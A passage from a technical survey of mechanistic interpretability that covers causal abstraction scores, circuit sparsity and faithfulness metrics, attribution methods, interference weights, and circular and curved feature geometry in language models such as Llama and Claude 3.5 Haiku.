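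The table gives the IIA, in per cent, in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The first two variables are both the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the first for simple questions about colours and the second for school science questions. The third is the country of a city, and the fourth is the carry in two-digit addition.

| Nodes | Position, colours | Position, science | Country | Carried one |
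|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 91 | 84 | 64 | 65 |
| Coordinates | 73 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| Principal components | 74 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| SAE features | 65 | 67 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 72 | 53 | 45 |

SAE features did worse than plain coordinates on all four variables, and on the first two they did worse than swapping everything. This is evidence against using SAE features as nodes, at least for variables that researchers define in advance. Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates neurons, but they are mostly axes of the residual stream, so the result does not apply to the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used to find small circuits.

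Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS did best, because it builds its directions from labelled swaps, while the other methods can only select from a fixed set. Its result shows that there is a better subspace for the swap than the ones the other methods found. Given the parasite results, though, we cannot assume that the network uses that subspace as the program specifies.

In a competition later in 2025, one team added non-linear functions to DAS during training. This raised the best IIA for the country variable from 64 to 79 per cent, but did not improve on the best score of 65 per cent for the carry variable. A simple version of the method did about as well as one containing an extra network. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and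 call for more controls.

The carried one in addition shows how a better score can mislead. Take 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source. The source has no carry, so swapping the variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of the variable in Llama and none in Gemma 2 2B, and hoped that more complex feature spaces would do better. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues used the slightly extended linear map to control Llama's answers in the predicted way. But when they ablated the plane the map had found, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, close to the effect of ablating a random plane. They could also link the same carry information to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten. These results strongly suggest a parasite, though they don't completely rule out a real carry variable, because a network can sometimes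 compensate for an ablation.

Sutter and colleagues also plotted where normal inputs lie in the plane and what the model outputs when an input is moved elsewhere in it. For real subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For both parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. Such a plot is a useful check on any alignment with a high IIA.

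### Several programs with perfect scores

Even without illusions, more than one program may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to try every candidate. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "at least one but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two programs with different intermediate variables. Both had perfect IIA, and each fitted several different groups of neurons.

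They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for subnetworks that compute XOR on their own and then asking which logic gate each neuron implements. Many subnetworks made no errors, and a single subnetwork could have several consistent interpretations. So neither the program nor its location was unique under either approach.

XOR has only four inputs, which gives 16 base-source pairs for each variable and few chances to tell two programs apart. A richer task allows more swaps that could eliminate a wrong program, but a larger network also has more places where a wrong program could fit. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness is necessary. Any program that lets someone predict or control the network could be enough for that purpose, but finding out which variables the network uses requires further criteria.

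### Two programs for the animals

The animal example also has two programs that pass, and both describe something the network does. In the small version, the attribute program computes each animal detector from two variables, size and furriness. With the elephant as the base and the shrew as the source, swapping size changes the activation vector from (0.8, −0.6) to (−0.8, −0.6). The elephant reading falls from 1 to −0.28, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the lizard reading rises to 0.96. The program predicts exactly these numbers, and its predictions are also exact for every other swap.

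The animal program has a single variable, the animal present, with four possible values. It looks up the size, the furriness and the detector outputs for that animal. Its alignment assigns both coordinates to that variable, so a swap copies the source's whole vector, and every circuit responds as it would to the source. This program also has an IIA of 100 per cent. In the large version, the swap would copy the 50-dimensional animal subspace and leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged.

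Suppose one program contains the animal, size and furriness as three variables that an experimenter can set independently. The experimenter keeps the elephant and its furriness but takes the size from the shrew. The program then predicts an elephant reading of 1, a size of −0.8 and a furriness of −0.6. The only vector with those size and furriness readings is (−0.8, −0.6), and its elephant reading is −0.28. No activation vector produces all three outputs, so the program fails under any alignment map, including a non-linear one. This is consistent with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, because its third assumption does not hold for this combination of outputs. The result requires recording all three circuits on the same run. If each run recorded only one, the assumption could hold, and the program might pass under a flexible map.

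In fifty dimensions, the failure is easier to miss. Each attribute contributes little to the elephant reading, so replacing one with a parrot's usually changes the reading by a few hundredths at most. If the test only checked whether the elephant detector was still on, the combined program would pass nearly every swap of a single attribute. Replacing 25 attributes would cut the reading to about half. Swapping the animal alone exposes the problem. The program then predicts a parrot, but the activation vector in that subspace stays the same because all fifty attributes are unchanged.

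The animal program passes only because it treats the animal as one variable with a thousand values. A program with a thousand separate yes-or-no variables, like the nodes of the animal dictionary, would need at least one coordinate for each, but the subspace has only fifty.

A program can include both sets if the animals depend on the attributes. Size, furriness and the rest are then variables at this layer, and the animals are variables at the next one, after the ReLU. This is the attribute program with its detector outputs named as variables, and it passes every swap. It has fifty edges into each of a thousand animals, but IIA does not depend on the number of edges, so this program gets the same perfect score as the one in which a single animal variable determines everything.

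## Measuring how sparse a circuit is

Circuit sparsity distinguishes the two animal programs because it counts nodes and edges. An empty graph would score best on this count alone, so researchers report the count together with faithfulness.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Choose a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over a set of prompts. Let m(M) be its value in the whole model, m(∅) its value with every node ablated, m(C) its value with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(M∖C) its value with only the circuit ablated. Then

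faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. For example, if the four values are 5, 1, 4 and 2, faithfulness is 3/4 and completeness is 1/4.

The second score, completeness, can reveal backup mechanisms. Suppose two paths through the network can each produce the right answer alone. A circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other path still works when the circuit is ablated. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a stricter definition of completeness by Wang and co-authors, which requires that after any subset of the circuit is removed, the rest of the circuit behaves like the model without that subset. A circuit of 200 nodes has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, which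 is too many to check.

To compare two kinds of node, researchers estimate each node's effect on m, keep the k nodes with the largest effects, ablate the rest, and measure faithfulness and completeness on new prompts. They repeat this for many values of k and plot both scores against k. The sparser kind reaches high faithfulness and low completeness with fewer nodes.

Marks and colleagues used this procedure for their early comparison of SAE features with neurons in Pythia-70M. Features also did better on completeness: ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, while getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds. But the circuits that people can read are less faithful than the best ones. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they kept only 86 nodes so that they could label them all by hand, and this circuit had a faithfulness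 of 0.21. They also left the first two layers intact in every test, because components there respond to particular words and the test sentences contained words that the scoring sentences did not.

### Estimating each node's effect

The exact effect of a node is the change in m when an experimenter replaces its value v on one prompt ("The parents") with its value v′ on another ("The parent"). Measuring this takes one run of the model per node, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many nodes at once. The simplest, attribution patching, multiplies the difference in value by the slope of m:

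(v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

This works well when m responds linearly to v. Suppose instead that m equals v up to v = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If v is 4 and v′ is 0, the true effect is 1, but the slope at v = 4 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

Integrated gradients uses the average slope at n points between v′ and v:

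(v − v′) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, taken at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′) for i = 1 to n

With n = 10, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. More points would bring it closer to 1, but each point requires another backward pass through the network.

RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and co-authors published in 2025, requires only one backward pass. It treats a nonlinear function as multiplication by the factor the function applied to that input. In the example, the function turned 4 into 1, so the slope becomes 1/4 and the estimate is exactly 1. In Llama, RelP treats the attention patterns, the divisors that normalise each layer's input, and the factor σ(x) in the MLP's nonlinear function x·σ(x) as constants.

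Llama's MLP neurons also multiply two numbers together, which would make the contributions add up to twice the product. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each number's contribution (its value times its slope) is also 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both contributions, so they sum to 6.

### Neurons and SAE features in Llama

Arora and colleagues applied the procedure to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks, which differed in what came between the subject and the verb. For each task, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. The candidate nodes were the coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the MLP activations (the values of the neurons inside the layer). They also tried SAE features for the first three sites, and included an SAE's error term in the circuit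 if the term scored high enough.

The hundredfold advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs appeared with integrated gradients, which still left the neuron circuits somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. RelP removed that difference, and its circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank the nodes but measured both scores on the unmodified model.

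Each coordinate of the MLP output is a weighted sum of the neurons, so the outputs contain no information that the activations lack, but the sums spread each neuron's effect over many coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that the scores of MLP activations varied more widely than those of MLP outputs, with more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for much of the behaviour. The hundredfold difference appeared again in Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Increasing the number of SAE features in the 2B model from about 16,000 to 65,000 hardly changed the size of the SAE circuits.

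A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons had up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and reaching 80 per cent faithfulness took about 100,000 of them, too many for anyone to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama, and Arora and colleagues had to select nodes by hand, picking 23 with meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the neurons they had labelled "Texas", the model named the capitals of other states, as expected from the labels.

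### Choices that change the count

The size of a measured circuit is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that is equally faithful. A poor attribution method includes useless nodes and leaves out useful ones, so it needs a larger k to reach the same faithfulness. If the method works better for one kind of node than for another, it also distorts the comparison between them. RelP improved the circuits of SAE features in Llama only slightly, and a method that suited those features better might make their circuits look sparser than neuron circuits again.

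No attribution method is best everywhere. On the MIB benchmark, where the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, Arora and colleagues measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. Over five tasks, RelP and attribution patching both averaged 0.08, and the better version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

The measured size of a circuit also depends on the baseline used for ablation. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a component whose value is constant and non-zero on every prompt. Replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can exclude it. Setting it to zero may ruin the output, in which case the circuit must include it. Arora and colleagues checked their results with both average and zero baselines, and neurons still gave the sparsest circuits of the raw coordinates.

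Some behaviours are also easier to preserve than others. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but refining the prediction took much denser computation in later layers. Circuits for subject-verb agreement may be small partly because the metric compares only two tokens.

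The averaging method can change the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, the circuit's is 9 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and the baseline is zero on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 0.84, while averaging the two prompts' ratios gives 0.55. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports a substantial difference of this kind for a published circuit for predicting the name of the person who receives something, and finds that the score also depends on the order of the names in the prompt.

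These choices affect which nodes appear in the graph as well as how many. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that one attribution method based on integrated gradients returns structurally different circuits when such settings vary. It recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is. The settings could easily account for a twofold difference in circuit size between two kinds of node, but probably not for the hundredfold difference in Llama.

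### Influence from error nodes

An error node counts as one node, although in Pythia-70M it bundles 512 numbers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of an attribution graph depends on its error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

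B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues derive two scores from these influences. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score, which is unrelated to completeness under ablation, is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, weighted toward the nodes that most influence the output.

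In a chain of three steps from a token to the output, each node after the token might get 80 per cent of its input from the previous node and 20 per cent from an error node. The completeness score would then be 0.8, but the replacement score would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51. Long chains therefore have low replacement scores even when each step is fairly well explained.

This probably accounts for much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. In graphs for one prompt, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for single-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The higher replacement score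 may therefore come partly from merging steps that the original network performs separately, as in the chain of "Copenhagen" features.

The completeness score also shows what pruning costs. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym to four different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a software library for building such graphs, and warn of the same problem when much of a graph's influence starts at error nodes.

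Both scores describe the replacement model, so a graph can score well and still be wrong about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by ablating features in the original model. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they perturbed features, the predicted and actual changes agreed reasonably well one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

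These measurements also appear to conflict with the Llama results, because both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues had set every weakly active neuron to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the measurements leave out the obvious comparison, which is to run the same tracing method on the model's neurons without zeroing the weakly active ones.

### Complexity that the graph leaves out

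A graph can also be small because it leaves out the difficult part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show how the model selected that word. Attention heads select it by attending to what followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt, and the graph treats their attention patterns as fixed.

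On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter in the prompt but does not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Both graphs would be much larger if the fixed attention patterns were counted as part of the explanation.

Complexity can also be spread across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features that promoted the word each responded to only some of the prompts, and they became more specific as the dictionary grew. Each prompt's graph could be small, but a graph covering all twelve prompts would need the nodes from every one of those graphs. The size circuit in the animal example has the same problem.

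### Edges that come from superposition

Global graphs also suffer from interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features share too few dimensions, the weights between them also overlap. The network that stores five features in a plane should need only five edges to copy each feature to its own output. But all 25 dot products between its feature directions are nonzero, and the 20 that connect different features are interference weights.

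Half of those twenty weights are about −0.81, almost as large in magnitude as a real weight of 1, so removing small weights would not solve the problem. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight the network would have if it had room for every feature. The other is based on whether the loss rises when the weight is removed. Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, and filters that take less computation miss some cases. For instance, a filter based on how often two features are active together will miss a feature that keeps another one inactive.

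In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all the weights that connect tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

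They scored weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the rise in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse:

½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here *a* is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits on one input, *p* is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, and the average is over inputs. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

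Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70 per cent of weights, the loss rose by only 0.01, and when they removed 85 per cent, it rose by 0.07. But keeping only 1 per cent, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, did serious damage. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent lowered the loss on average, although many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

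Interference therefore explains only part of the density. Turner and colleagues suspect that making this graph sparse requires different variables rather than a better filter, because the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. For example, variables for languages and parts of speech might replace many separate edges between tokens. Some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, so better transcoder features might also help.

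### Counting bits instead of nodes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed using description length instead in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). This is the number of bits needed to communicate the explanation. They developed the measure for SAEs, where it removes the advantage of very wide dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary has 1,024 directions and uses 20 of them per input, while another has about a million and uses 14. The second is sparser by L0, but naming a direction takes 10 bits in the first dictionary and 20 in the second. If each coefficient takes another 8 bits, the totals are 20 × 18 = 360 bits and 14 × 28 = 392 bits. The larger dictionary itself also takes more bits to transmit.

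In a test on images of handwritten digits, features for substantial line segments scored better on this measure than features for whole memorised digits or for tiny fragments. Ayonrinde and co-authors also require that people can understand each feature separately, because a very short code may be impossible to read.

The same idea could apply to circuits. Suppose a hundred circuits read each of the thousand animals. With the fifty attributes as the only nodes, these circuits need five million edges. If the explanation first defines each animal by its attributes, it needs 50,000 weights for the definitions and 100,000 edges for the circuits. Description length counts each definition once, however many circuits use it, and would also count the contents of an error node or an attention pattern. The result depends on how precisely the explanation must match the network and on which code the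 researcher chooses, so two people could reasonably get different answers.

### Does the sparsest graph have the right variables?

Sparse graphs are easier to read, but that doesn't show that their nodes are the quantities the network uses. Some mathematical results do support that claim. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) studies data generated by hidden variables that change over time, each depending on only a few earlier ones. It proves that a model which fits the data with the sparsest possible graph recovers the hidden variables, except for their order and the scale of each.

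A small example shows why sparsity can identify variables. Suppose one later unit depends only on z₁ and another only on z₂, so the graph has two edges. Any other pair of coordinates for the same plane gives at least three edges, unless it just reorders or rescales z₁ and z₂.

If the second unit instead reads z₁ + z₂, the original graph has three edges, but a graph with z₁ and z₁ + z₂ as its variables has only two. The sparsest graph then omits z₂, even if z₂ was one of the real hidden variables. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a condition on the connections, which fails here because z₁ affects everything that z₂ affects. The theorem also assumes that the observations determine the hidden variables, that these variables do not influence each other at the same moment, and that their effects vary enough from case to case.

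Language models do not clearly meet such conditions. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) find circuits by using linear regression with a sparsity penalty to predict each component's activation from a few earlier ones. They avoid relying on identifiability theorems because their method omits some causes, treats nonlinear layers as linear, and has error terms that are not independent random noise. Superposition adds another difficulty, because no choice of fifty coordinates contains all 1,050 quantities in the animal example.

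Sparsity can track real structure in a network, so the simplest graph may be more than a convenient description. Rotating the residual stream together with the weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, which means the stream's axes are arbitrary. But the directions that components read and write are not arbitrary, because the rotation preserves every dot product between a vector that one component writes and a vector that another reads. The Llama results are further evidence, since the small circuits appeared in the coordinates on which the MLP's nonlinear function acts.

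The simplest description of a behaviour can misrepresent the mechanism. A single addition node would give the right answer for 36 + 59, but Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which a single addition node would not predict. Sparsity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between graphs only if they predict the effects of interventions about equally well.

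The usual test of faithfulness is impossible for some graphs. In the two-dimensional animal example, making all six readings into nodes gives one edge per circuit, the fewest possible. To test the size circuit on an elephant, an experimenter would keep the size reading at 0.8 and set the other five readings to their averages, which are all zero. But no activation vector meets these conditions, because a vector with a size of 0.8 and a furriness of 0 has an elephant reading of 0.64. The experimenter can instead ablate edges rather than nodes, giving each circuit its own altered copy of the activation vector. The graph with six edges then has a faithfulness of 1.

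## Circular and curved features in language models

Real language models also contain features whose arrangement carries meaning. Several models place weekdays and months in order around circles, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of a line of text as a position on a curve. In both cases, when researchers moved the activation vector to another point on the shape, the model's output changed to match.

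### Days and months on circles

Two unrelated one-dimensional features would fill a plane, so a flat cloud of points does not prove that a network has a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) therefore calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds with one direction each would never be active together.

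The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are irreducible by this definition. A day at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other, however we rotate the axes. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven points, so the feature is rarely zero along any axis.

Real activations are noisier, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest share of points close to a single line. The weekdays in GPT-2 small scored 0.95 bits and 48 per cent. Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes by grouping SAE directions by cosine similarity and rebuilding the activation vectors from one group at a time. The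 groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation vector at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then replaced this point with the one for another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this usually changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

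With the probe fitted at layer 8 of Mistral, a swap at that layer raised the logit of the expected day to an average of 2.58 above that of the original answer. The plane from the SAE grouping gave a difference of 2.01 there, but it worked better than the probe at other layers. At layer 6, it gave 2.32, while the probe left the two answers about level. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral determines the day from the angle.

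These swaps are good evidence that the plane as a whole matters to the calculation. They don't show which directions within it the later layers use, because each swap set both coordinates at once. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do this arithmetic. It answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

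The most detailed study is of text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability. To do this, the model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42, and " aluminum." needs ten more, so it does not fit.

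Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe predicts the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that together cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three are active at a time, and their weighted sum comes close to the average vector for every count. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million, which the team trained with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

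Attention heads build the curve. Five heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. In effect, each head multiplies a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum is curved. These five heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers.

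To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count. Making this swap within the six-dimensional subspace alone changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating the subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline.

### Comparing the count with the line width

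The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, on a similar curve. An attention head compares the count with the width by taking the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from the newline. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would be their product, which keeps growing with the count and so would not peak where the line is nearly full.

Placing the counts and widths on a circle solves this problem. Suppose a count of i sits at 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees. Their dot product is then cos(2(k − i)°), which peaks when the line is full. If the head first rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the peak moves to k − i = 5, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when five characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width.

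The peak is very broad: with 15 characters remaining, the dot product is still cos 20°, or 0.94. Extra dimensions sharpen it. With three circles, whose angles grow by 2, 4 and 6 degrees per character, the average dot product at that point is (0.94 + 0.77 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.74. The real curve is fairly close to this construction. Gurnee and colleagues report that circles of this kind explain at most 10 per cent less variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

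Some attention heads, called boundary heads, twist the count curve in this way. A single head is not enough, because one of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model uses about three heads per layer with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Gurnee and colleagues think this step must involve more than the boundary, since it does not explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

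The account also led them to a way of fooling the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in code listings, where it marks where the count restarts. Inserting "@@" into the prose example drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

### What the feature graph costs

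The feature graph and the curve describe the same computation, but the graph needs many more parts. Gurnee and colleagues give no total number of nodes or edges for either description, but we can estimate the difference for one step. If the line width has about ten features, as the count does, the graph needs up to 100 weights between pairs of features to describe one boundary head, and up to 300 for three heads. Describing each head as a map between two six-dimensional subspaces takes 36 numbers. The circle construction needs one number per head, the offset.

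As in the animal example, a per-input graph leaves out most of this complexity. On the aluminum prompt, the graph shows one feature for 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. It does not show that these features belong to a family of ten, or that the same head would perform the same comparison on a line of 120 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra parts a "complexity tax". They regard the feature graph as a true description that makes the computation look needlessly complicated. But they say they probably could not have found the curve without the features. They began with only probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model represented the line width separately from the count, or that it stored the width only at newlines. Finding the curve also took a lot of work and depended on knowing which quantity to plot. For the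 part of the computation that predicts the next word, they had only the features.

### Tests in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count curve in several families of open models. The table gives the accuracy of each model's newline predictions and the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer |
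|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |

Most of these models have a smooth curve, and three dimensions usually capture at least 94 per cent of its variance. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the span of the most position-sensitive SAE features preserves the curve almost completely. So the curve is not unique to Claude, though it appears in later layers in these models than in Claude.

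The evidence that these models use the curve is weaker. T-Tech did not intervene on the curve and describes its probe results as correlational. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but one is far better at predicting newlines. T-Tech also wrapped all its text at 150 characters, so the character count and the number of characters remaining always add up to about 150, and probing cannot show which of the two a model represents.

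*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, with mixed results. For bracket depth and table columns, over 90 per cent of the variance between the average vectors lay along one dimension. Indentation generally needed two or three dimensions, and table rows needed one to four. The size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order, although linear probes could partly predict a number's size.

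Even the result for brackets is ambiguous. In Gemma 2 2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 stood apart. One dimension could therefore explain most of the variance by separating depth 0 from the rest, even if the depths do not lie in order along a curve. The probe for bracket depth was at least 99 per cent accurate on its training data but only 53 to 57 per cent on new data.

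Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head changes the distances between values. For indentation, the largest change was much greater in Qwen than in the Gemma models, and the heads responsible kept the values in order, as Claude's boundary heads do. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads changed the distances almost as much but did not preserve the order. Swapping three directions between inputs reduced the indentation probes' accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while swapping random directions made almost no difference. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that this shows where the information is, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

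### Does superposition explain the arrangement?

In 2024 Jake Mendel argued, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that a perfect list of features would still leave the arrangement of their directions unexplained. Suppose an SAE has no reconstruction error, and we can describe every feature in words and know when it is active. If superposition fully explained the activation space, we could rebuild the space from this list using random, nearly perpendicular directions and lose nothing important.

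But the rebuilt space would no longer have the weekdays in order around a circle, so a model that calculates with the angle could not use it. Supplying the original directions would restore the order, but Mendel does not count a huge table of numbers as an explanation. Mendel also points out that features with related meanings cluster together, which random positions would not produce. The missing theory might be a collection of special cases, an addition to superposition, or a replacement for it, and Mendel gives the last option substantial probability.

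Mendel allowed that a more sophisticated account might also specify the correlations between features. A later commenter objected that this concedes nearly all of his argument, because the full set of correlations almost determines the features' positions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) support this objection experimentally in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small network to take a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage and compress it into 1,000 numbers. The network's representations of the months formed a circle, though the task involved no calendar arithmetic.

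The months form a circle because January occurs near December and February more often than near August. When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when one raises the reading of the other, the change is usually correct. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. It put them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and made them all perpendicular when it had 12.

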